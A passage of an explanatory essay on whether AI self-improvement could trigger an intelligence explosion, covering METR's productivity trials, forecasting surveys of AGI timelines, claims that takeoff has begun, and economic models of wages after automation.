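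OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for tracking dangerous abilities, covers AI self-improvement, cybersecurity, and biological and chemical weapons. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The next level, Critical, is much closer to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. It requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

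A rating of High therefore fits METR's picture of AI as a strong assistant at Anthropic, and does not indicate that the model can develop its successor. The company assigned the rating itself, although a developer has little obvious reason to exaggerate a rating that brings extra safeguards. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, does expect the current pace to lead to recursive self-improvement. He bases this on how much AI already contributes to research, and he wants progress to go only as fast as confidence in its safety allows.

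### When developers misjudged their own speed

A weakness of most of these reports is that nobody did the same work without AI for comparison. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues, describes an experiment METR ran in 2025 that did make this comparison. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to either allow or prohibit AI.

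Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took them 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They spent time writing instructions, waiting for the model and correcting its output, and apparently did not notice how much it added up.

The trial shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, but it is weak evidence of how useful AI is now. The models dated from early 2025, and the developers knew their projects so well that AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. A task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while the developers' estimate implied 48, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same size would reduce the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported to eightfold.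 The staff would have to be wrong by a factor of 12 for there to be no gain.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took about 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both ranges include no change, but METR believed that the true gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, so the experiment missed the cases where it helped most.

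This makes the cleanest evidence harder to get just as the question becomes more important. An AI company could still run such a trial on its own staff by comparing the latest model with one from six months earlier. Staff would give up less that way than if they had to work without a model.

Faster programming might also contribute little if the research it serves is poor. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

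Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and authors who have spent months on a question judge someone else's answer strictly. The models were also weaker than those Anthropic was using internally by October. Still, the pattern matches what METR heard at Anthropic and OpenAI's figures on planning. AI now does much of the building and testing, but people still supply most of the judgment about what is worth building and whether the results mean anything.

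### Why a doubled pace does not sustain itself

Even if METR's central estimate is right and AI caused most of the acceleration, the doubled pace does not show whether progress is self-sustaining. To be self-sustaining, progress would have to keep speeding up after a company stopped adding staff and computers, and Anthropic has been adding both.

Jones's equation shows how different they are. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so the return to research is 1, and research effort and efficiency were both tripling every year before AI became useful. If AI then quadruples research effort, the pace of efficiency growth doubles at once. The table shows the pace in later years as a multiple of the old pace. In the last column, AI's contribution keeps growing, and every 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises research effort by 1.2 per cent.

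| Years after the pace doubles | AI helps once, staff and computers keep growing | AI helps once, staff and computers stop growing | AI keeps helping more, staff and computers stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 5.9 |

Only the last column shows self-sustaining acceleration, but a measurement at the start would show a doubled pace in every case. METR's comparison of scores before and after October 2025 shows that the pace probably rose, but one year is too short to tell what shape the curve will take.

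A fourth case is perhaps the closest to Anthropic's. AI keeps improving research as it gets better, but only half as strongly as a self-sustaining loop requires, while staff and computing power keep growing as before. The pace settles at exactly twice the old one. It stays there while the company keeps expanding, and falls back to the old pace in a little under two years if expansion stops. In this simple model, a loop with a fraction s of the required strength multiplies the long-run pace by 1/(1 − s), so a loop at half strength should produce a lasting doubling.

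Naam estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. By the same formula, this implies a lasting speed-up of only 11 to 25 per cent, which fits the bottom of METR's range but not its central estimate. Either the loop is stronger than he calculated, or a burst of improvement in AI tools has temporarily pushed the pace above its long-run level, or METR's figure is too high. The 15 per cent threshold that Cunningham and colleagues derived can't show which explanation is right, because its inputs are just as uncertain.

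A loop at half strength could still lead to an explosion later, because its strength, s, can change. METR found that AI's contribution was growing and expected autonomous work to matter more soon. If AI took over choosing research problems as well as programming, the remaining human bottleneck would shrink and s could rise quickly. The long-run pace is twice the old one when s is 0.5 and five times the old one when s is 0.8. When s reaches 1, the formula has no finite answer. But s could also fall if AI used up the improvements that are easy to test.

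The most direct evidence would be a company whose models improved faster and faster while its staff and computing power stayed fixed. Companies under competitive pressure are unlikely to keep both fixed for long. The next best evidence would be regular figures on staff, computing power for training and experiments, and the time between model generations, together with trials of old and new models on the same research. METR saw some of these data at Anthropic, but Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative before publication.

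## Forecasts, surveys and the record of past predictions

People have put dates on the Singularity for sixty years, and some of those dates have passed. In 1965, I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The same year, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, which was also wrong.

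Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

Ray Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The 2029 forecast is unusually easy to check because in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under detailed written rules, that a computer would pass a Turing test by that year. In a Turing test, judges try to tell a computer from a person. It would be much harder to judge whether the Singularity had arrived, because Kurzweil defined it by the total amount of machine intelligence, which he estimated from computing power. Hardware could reach his figure by 2045 even if machines lacked the abilities he expected.

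### How well the old predictions did

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made many predictions for 2009. In 2010 he graded 147 of them himself, rating 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, which put 86 per cent in the top two categories. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later had volunteers grade the 2009 predictions, and they judged at most about half to be true or largely true. When he repeated this for the book's 2019 predictions, volunteers rated more than half as plainly false.

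Kurzweil's score depends heavily on how strictly a grader reads his wording. For example, he predicted that in 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. The software existed by then, but most people still typed. The volunteer graders were not professional assessors, but they had less reason than Kurzweil to be generous. His predictions were less accurate twenty years ahead than ten, which is a reason for caution about his predictions for 2029 and 2045. Some of his predictions for 2019 have since come true a few years late, which suggests that he predicts the direction of change better than its timing.

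In 2012, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, and over a third of these put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. A date that near is exciting, but nobody can check it for years. They also reported that experts' dates were much like those of amateurs, and that current predictions were much like ones that had already failed. AI Impacts later reported an error in the analysis behind these comparisons, so they are less reliable than the finding that many predictions fall 15 to 25 years ahead.

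The record of failed predictions shows that a confident date from a well-informed person is weak evidence without a good argument behind it. It does not show that the next date will be wrong, because the earlier predictions will have failed even if human-level AI eventually arrives.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys at least do not rely on the people keenest to make predictions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The experts expected superintelligence to follow in less than thirty years.

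AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants are told to consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone has adopted it, and to assume that science continues without a major disruption. In a separate question, they estimate when machines will be able to take over every occupation completely. The table gives the years by which the combined answers put the chance of each at 50 per cent.

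| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two columns contradict each other. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could take over every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first. In the latest survey it is 56 years later. Each participant answers only a random selection of the questions, so most of them probably never had to reconcile the two dates. Participants may also picture abstract tasks for the first question and surgeons or teachers for the second. Anyone who quotes only one column can make AI researchers look alarmed or relaxed, depending on which column they choose.

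Recent news also seems to strongly affect the predicted date when machines could do every task. The date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in one year, soon after the release of ChatGPT.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that for the latest round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10 per cent replied. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. AI Impacts released the results only in September 2026, so they miss nearly two years of progress. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

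AI Impacts also asks survey participants how likely an argument for the intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, they would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. In 2016, 29 per cent of participants called the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, and half called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median answer in 2022 was "about even chance", and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that a majority again chose that answer or a higher one in 2023.

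This is far from a consensus for or against Good. The question was also conditional on AI already doing the research, so the answers don't forecast whether or when an explosion will happen. In 2022 the median participant gave an 80 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. Many researchers therefore seem to accept that progress would speed up greatly over decades but doubt that this would take only a few years.

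The 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also disagreed about when AI might start to improve itself repeatedly and whether an intelligence explosion would follow. In October 2026, the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers about recursive self-improvement, which it defined as a system helping to create a better version of itself that can then continue the process with little human intervention. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 26 per cent thought this already existed, 21 per cent expected it within two years and 35 per cent expected it in three to 25 years. Respondents may have disagreed about whether it already exists mostly because they interpreted "little human intervention" differently.

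### Panels, prediction sites and modellers

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting other events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person.

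The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of a date before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance of one after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that chance moves the experts' even-odds date to the late 2050s, so a newspaper report that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be misleading.

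The question also asks what other panellists will say, which is slightly different from asking what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier report that treated forecasts of how panellists would vote as probabilities of the events themselves, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus. In August 2025, the median forecast for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, with the middle half of forecasts running from late 2027 to 2041. By March 2026, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, the median was September 2032. It hardly moved during months of rapid progress on tests of AI, perhaps partly because of how the question defines general AI. The system must get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine,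 and it must direct a robot that assembles a complicated model car. A program that did all AI research but couldn't direct the robot would therefore not qualify.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI research accelerates out of control in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year when the event could come long after that year but only slightly before it.

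The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates later, then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group estimated that AI had progressed 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*.

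METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's estimate, Eli Lifland's median forecast for this milestone was about 2030. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

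The group reached similar dates in several ways. A straight-line projection of "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running, gave the second half of 2027, and a projection of how much faster staff say AI makes them gave mid-2028. But most of the methods use data from Anthropic, so they are not independent. In August the group had also taken some encouragement from three methods that agreed on when AI would automate coding. Less than three months later, METR published a speed-up that had a probability of under 4 per cent even in the group's most aggressive model.

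| Forecast | What has to happen | Assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers alone beat the best human team without AI | Nobody deliberately slows progress | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | One system passes a long conversation test and assembles a model car, among other tasks | None | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | 2042 |
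| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats 90 per cent of professionals in all mainly non-physical work | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | No major disruption to science | 2098 |

Differences in definition explain only part of this 70-year range. The AI Futures Project expects all white-collar work to be automated soon after the arrival of its AI researcher, which would help build the system that does that work. This milestone is close to the Institute's definition of AGI, but the forecast dates are still about two decades apart. That gap reflects a real disagreement about whether automated research would quickly lead to the automation of other work.

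A model's internal assumptions can matter just as much. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that in an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model, changing one setting could move the predicted automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether METR's time horizon grows faster than exponentially, and the data do not yet show whether it does.

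Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that the AI researcher arrives in 2027 slightly below 50 per cent. He also thinks many people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier. Naam objects that, on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. This seems the best reason to doubt the 2027 date, because the forecast depends on AI doing real research.

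### What expert opinion can establish

Recent results suggest that cautious forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. In spring 2026 the institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks of up to about three and a half hours. While the survey was still open, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours 6 minutes on the same measure.

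Mathematics may provide a larger surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026, and an Anthropic mathematician claimed another in November. If either proof holds, it came well over a decade before 2040.

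This doesn't mean experts are equally wrong about AGI, because an Olympiad has fixed questions and clear answers, and AI has improved fastest where programs can check the results. Other forecasts have been far too optimistic. The annual *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, judged that two of its ten predictions for the past year had come true in full, five were partly right and three were wrong. Its latest edition ends with the prediction "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that nobody will be able to grade this prediction without a definition.

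*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts cannot have a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not happened yet, whereas a weather forecaster learns from hundreds of forecasts a year. AI experts can build a record on shorter-term questions, but skill at those may not carry over to predicting AGI. Surveys are also a poor way to find out whether research gets harder faster than AI makes researchers more productive, since that depends on facts about particular companies that most participants have never seen.

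Surveys show that many people who know the field take an intelligence explosion seriously, so a layman has no good reason to dismiss it as science fiction. The surveys are equally good evidence against being certain that it is coming. On the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 81 per cent and another quarter gave at most 30 per cent, so the median is a convenient summary but does not represent a consensus.

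### Claims that it has already begun

Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can escape. The essay describes change that people get used to as it happens, and calls the use of AI in AI research an early form of recursive self-improvement. Its account is closest to the loose sense of the Singularity, in which technological progress keeps speeding up.

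In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, complains that Altman never defines the term. Marcus tries several definitions and finds that none fits. People can still switch the systems off, they have not merged with machines, and no machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, as Good's definition requires.

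Parts of the essay can be tested. Altman expected systems that produce new insights in 2026 and robots that do tasks in the real world in 2027. The first prediction has held up well. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of a faster way to multiply large matrices, and independent mathematicians have since written up the argument. But this could have happened without any takeoff. A years-long worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI would be a better test of the event horizon claim, since it would show that people could still turn back.

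Elon Musk said on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, and welcomed people to the Singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he was responding to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced that he and Claude had proved it. Musk did not say which model he meant or offer further evidence.

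He seems to have counted an AI as superintelligent if it solved a problem that had defeated every mathematician. By that standard, an error in the proof or a finding that Alpöge had supplied the decisive ideas would undermine his claim. A correct proof found entirely by Claude would show very high ability in one field, but not that AI was improving itself ever faster. Six days later, in posts reproduced by am730's *「AI股神」看淡SpaceX及Tesla 馬斯克反擊借旗下AI爆粗嘲諷* (2026), Musk wrote that superintelligence and robots "will" vastly exceed all human activity, which suggests he thinks most of the change is still to come.

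Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that this was a strange kind of superintelligence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes him as saying that no car can yet drive itself everywhere in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and carmakers have billions of hours of training data. He also said that robots cannot do what an eight-year-old does without any training. Some readers objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers.

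LeCun's standard includes learning quickly and acting in the physical world. His objection is decisive if superintelligence means "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", the definition Outlook India quotes from Mark Zuckerberg. A car that learned to drive anywhere after a few dozen hours on the road would largely answer the objection. But an intelligence explosion could start while robots were still clumsy, if AI systems could do all the work of designing better AI. LeCun's examples are therefore stronger evidence against Musk's claim about superintelligence than against an explosion in software.

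*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) defends a claim closer to Good's, that AI produces new knowledge and people use some of it to build better AI. Bauschard admits that nobody has independently checked several of his examples. The multiplication result is among the best supported, since AI systems spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers. However, methods of this kind usually save work only on tables far too large for any real computer. His definition is also easy to meet, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. To distinguish a takeoff from that process, he would need to show that each comparable improvement in AI now takes less time than the last, even without more staff or computing power.

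## What economic models say about the need for human work

Forecasts of the Singularity mostly concern what machines will be able to do, not whether anyone would still pay people to work. Economists often approach the second question through a comparison made by the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief. In a line quoted in Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, he expected human labour to lose its place in production just as the horse's role was "first diminished and then eliminated".

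### Workers and horses

The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, according to the economist Brian Albrecht in *You are not a horse*. By 1960, about 3 million horses and mules remained on its farms.

Before their decline, horses had usually benefited from new technology. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that a horse could pull about 50 times as much on an English canal as on a road. The railway then cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one within about three years. But passengers and goods still had to reach the station, and the use of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Canals and railways replaced horses in some jobs but created others for them, while cars and tractors gradually became able to do almost all of their jobs.

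A long period of rising demand for one kind of labour doesn't guarantee that the demand will last. But we can't tell from the history of horses whether AI will replace people as generally as tractors replaced horses. Leontief expected trouble too early. In 1982 he saw unemployment rising from one business cycle to the next, but Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that the rise did not continue.

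The comparison with horses also fails because people own property, vote and buy things. Brynjolfsson and McAfee stress that people, unlike horses, own the machines, can pass laws about them and can revolt. A newspaper column reposted on Afflictor quotes Leontief's similar remark that horses with the vote might have got the necessary money out of Congress. But property and votes protect people's incomes without preserving the need for their work. Being a consumer gives even less protection, since people can spend only what they earn, own, borrow or receive. Their spending keeps people in work only if they want something that another person has to provide.

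In a passage reproduced by Free Market Alternative (2026), Albrecht argues that human obsolescence would take much more than capable machines, because he defines it as zero demand for human labour. Under this definition, no purchase anywhere would pay a person for making, shipping, designing or selling the product, or for cleaning the building it came from. Such an economy is hard to imagine, but even horses never became obsolete in this sense, since people still kept millions of them in 1960. A fall of nearly nine-tenths in the demand for workers would be a disaster even though some demand remained.

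### How a machine caps the wage

Once a machine can do a job, an employer won't pay a person more than the machine costs to do the same work. Suppose a worker costs $40 an hour, and a machine costs $100 to do what the worker does in an hour. If the machine's cost halves every year, it falls to $50 after one year, $25 after two, and about 10 cents after ten. The most an employer would pay a person therefore drops below the worker's $40 wage in the second year.

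The machine has no effect on this wage for more than a year because it is still too expensive to use, so steady pay is poor evidence that a job is safe.

The cap applies to one job, and the worker may find another that machines can't do. But if many displaced workers move into the same few occupations, they push down wages there. A machine that does only part of a job may instead raise the worker's wage, as when software takes over an engineer's calculations and leaves more time for design.

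What a wage can buy also depends on prices. If machines made everything 400 times cheaper, a wage of 10 cents would buy what $40 buys today. But prices are unlikely to fall that far for land or anything else machines can't make more of. Horses had some of this benefit, since the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but they also needed shelter, vets and the farmer's time. Comments on the LessWrong essay suggest that these other costs may have mattered more than feed.

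### When machine time has better uses

Many economists respond to the claim that humans would become obsolete with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, a machine doing one task can't do another at the same time, so it may be more efficient to leave people the work where their disadvantage is smallest.

Comparative advantage explains why people might still find work when AI can do it faster, but it doesn't determine how much they would earn. Suppose AI could do an hour of bookkeeping in one minute, and a company could earn $30 by using that minute to design drugs instead. Using AI for the bookkeeping would cost the company $30 in lost earnings, so it would gain by hiring a bookkeeper for anything less. If the company later had so many computers that the best remaining use of a minute earned 30 cents, it would pay the bookkeeper no more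 than 30 cents for the same hour of work.

The LessWrong essay explains why Ricardo's principle did not keep horses in work. In its example, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if that extra haulage earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse. Similarly, Ricardo's principle does not guarantee that a person's wage will cover food and rent.

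Machine time is likely to be scarce at first. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) consider a case where AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks but companies lack the computers to run it. An hour of machine work is then worth as much as an hour of human work, and the machine's owner makes a large profit. As companies add computers, both values fall together until machines do all the newly automated tasks. After that, wages for the tasks humans still do can recover.

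### Three models of wages after automation

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) adds machines that can replace workers to a standard growth model. At first the machines cost too much to use, and wages rise with output. Once they are cheap enough, investors keep building them until a machine earns only enough to justify its price. Human wages then have to match the machine's earnings, which fall with the price of computers.

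Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years. Given his other assumptions, the world economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year before the change and 45 per cent a year after it. Wages meanwhile halve every two years and may fall below what a person needs to live.

A small change to Hanson's model makes workers rich instead of destitute. The change is to assume that consumers always spend enough on services that only people can provide to keep labour's share of output at 5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent before machines took over. Wages drop when labour's share falls, but then grow by about 30 per cent a year, almost as fast as the economy, which doubles every 27 months.

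Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. They divide work into small tasks that differ in complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, machines can do more complex tasks. This automation raises wages as long as machines are plentiful and people are scarce in the remaining tasks, but it lowers wages once displaced workers crowd into too few tasks, unless investment in machines keeps up.

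They simulate four scenarios:

- **Business as usual:** machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Output and wages both grow by about 2 per cent a year.
- **Full automation in 20 years:** wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything. Output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year.
- **Full automation in five years:** wages collapse after about three years.
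- **A burst of automation, with some hard tasks left over:** wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when enough investment has made human labour scarce again.

In this model, the hourly wage collapses by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 units of output at the starting values to 0.5 after full automation, which is exactly what a worker would produce without any machines. The fall can also come with little warning. In another example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks and then drop by about 85 per cent.

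Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches a milder conclusion about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). His two main assumptions are that AI will be able to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, and that the total supply of computing power will grow without limit.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and hospitality is probably supplementary. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because growth would stop if that work depended on a fixed number of people. Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage does not prevent this, since a large enough trading partner can produce both goods. People may do bottleneck work alongside the machines or keep some supplementary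 work to themselves, but either way they earn no more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them.

Restrepo's paper says only that much of today's work "may never be automated", though Fortune (2026) reported it as an argument that most human work won't be automated. Such work survives because people do it too cheaply for automation to be worthwhile, so it can't be a source of ever-rising pay.

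Unlike Hanson, Restrepo finds that wages stop falling. In his model, each extra computer adds as much to output as the one before, because nothing else is in short supply. The price of computing power, measured in goods, therefore settles at a fixed level, and so does the wage cap. Better algorithms don't necessarily lower the cap. If they halved the computing needed for every kind of work, replacing a worker would take half as much computing power, but each unit of computing power would be worth twice as much.

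Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than before AI. A representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If that output were worth more than their wages in the AI economy, keeping them there would be inefficient, and competition rules out such inefficiency in the model.

This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh because the two papers use different starting points. Restrepo compares the AI economy with one that has no computing power at all, while Korinek and Suh start with machines already doing 61 per cent of tasks. In both models, full automation leaves workers at least as well off as they would be without machines, but people whose present wages depend on having machines to work with could still earn less than they do now.

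The argument is also weaker if workers need land, energy or tools that the AI economy could use more productively. Restrepo acknowledges that other scarce resources undermine it, though he expects AI to expand the supply of many of them. Korinek and Suh find a much larger effect. In their model, if a resource in fixed supply accounts for just 10 per cent of production, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and human labour loses its scarcity after about 25 years.

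| Model | What machines can do | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, no human-only services | Every job, at a cost that halves every two years | Halve every two years | Falls to zero |
| Hanson, with human-only services | Every other job | Drop, then rise with output | 5 per cent |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | 1 per cent more of the remaining tasks each year | Rise about 2 per cent a year | Falls slightly |
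| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Every task within 5 or 20 years | Collapse, then stay flat | Falls to zero |
| Restrepo | Every kind of work, given enough computing power | Settle at the value of the computing power saved | Falls to zero |

Korinek and Suh find a third possible outcome for wages when they add an extension in which machines also do research. With enough automation, technology and output grow towards infinity in finite time, and wages rise with them even though machines can do most of the work.

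### Rising pay and a shrinking share

Labour's share is the part of total income that people receive for working. It can fall while wages rise. If output grows tenfold and labour's share drops from 60 to 12 per cent, total pay doubles.

Korinek and Suh's equations show how far the two can diverge. The table uses the values from their simulations and a fixed saving rate.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth | Labour's long-run share |
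|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2 per cent | 2 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 9 per cent | 18 per cent | 18 per cent | zero |
| 12 per cent | 18 per cent | 12 per cent | zero |
| 20 per cent | 18 per cent | none, after a collapse | zero |

Wages grow fastest at 9 per cent, the rate at which labour's share begins to vanish. For rates between 9 and 18 per cent, the paper gives labour's share as one instead of zero. This must be a mistake, because wages in that range grow more slowly than output. The growth rates are not forecasts, because this version of the model leaves out land and every other fixed resource.

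In Restrepo's model, labour's share also approaches zero, but perhaps not soon. Once machines can do all bottleneck work, the share cannot exceed human brains' share of all computing power. He estimates that the world's computers perform 10^21 operations a second and gives 10^15 as a low estimate for one brain. On these figures, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the computing power of all those computers. The computers' power would have to grow about 800,000-fold before the limit on labour's share fell below 1 per cent, which would take about 20 years at one doubling a year.

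Some economists expect human work to remain valuable even if machines do most tasks. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that computers do an enormous number of tasks, yet households spend very little of their income on computing, because machines make their own output so cheap that most spending goes elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that capital's share of income falls to zero if some necessary tasks always require people, while labour's share falls to zero if machines can do everything. In their baseline case, human tasks dwindle but never disappear, and capital keeps about a third of income.

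Most income still went to workers after computing became cheap, because people were needed for the work that computers didn't do. The disagreement is about whether that will remain true, so past experience with computers can't settle what will happen to labour's share of income.

### Work that might remain human

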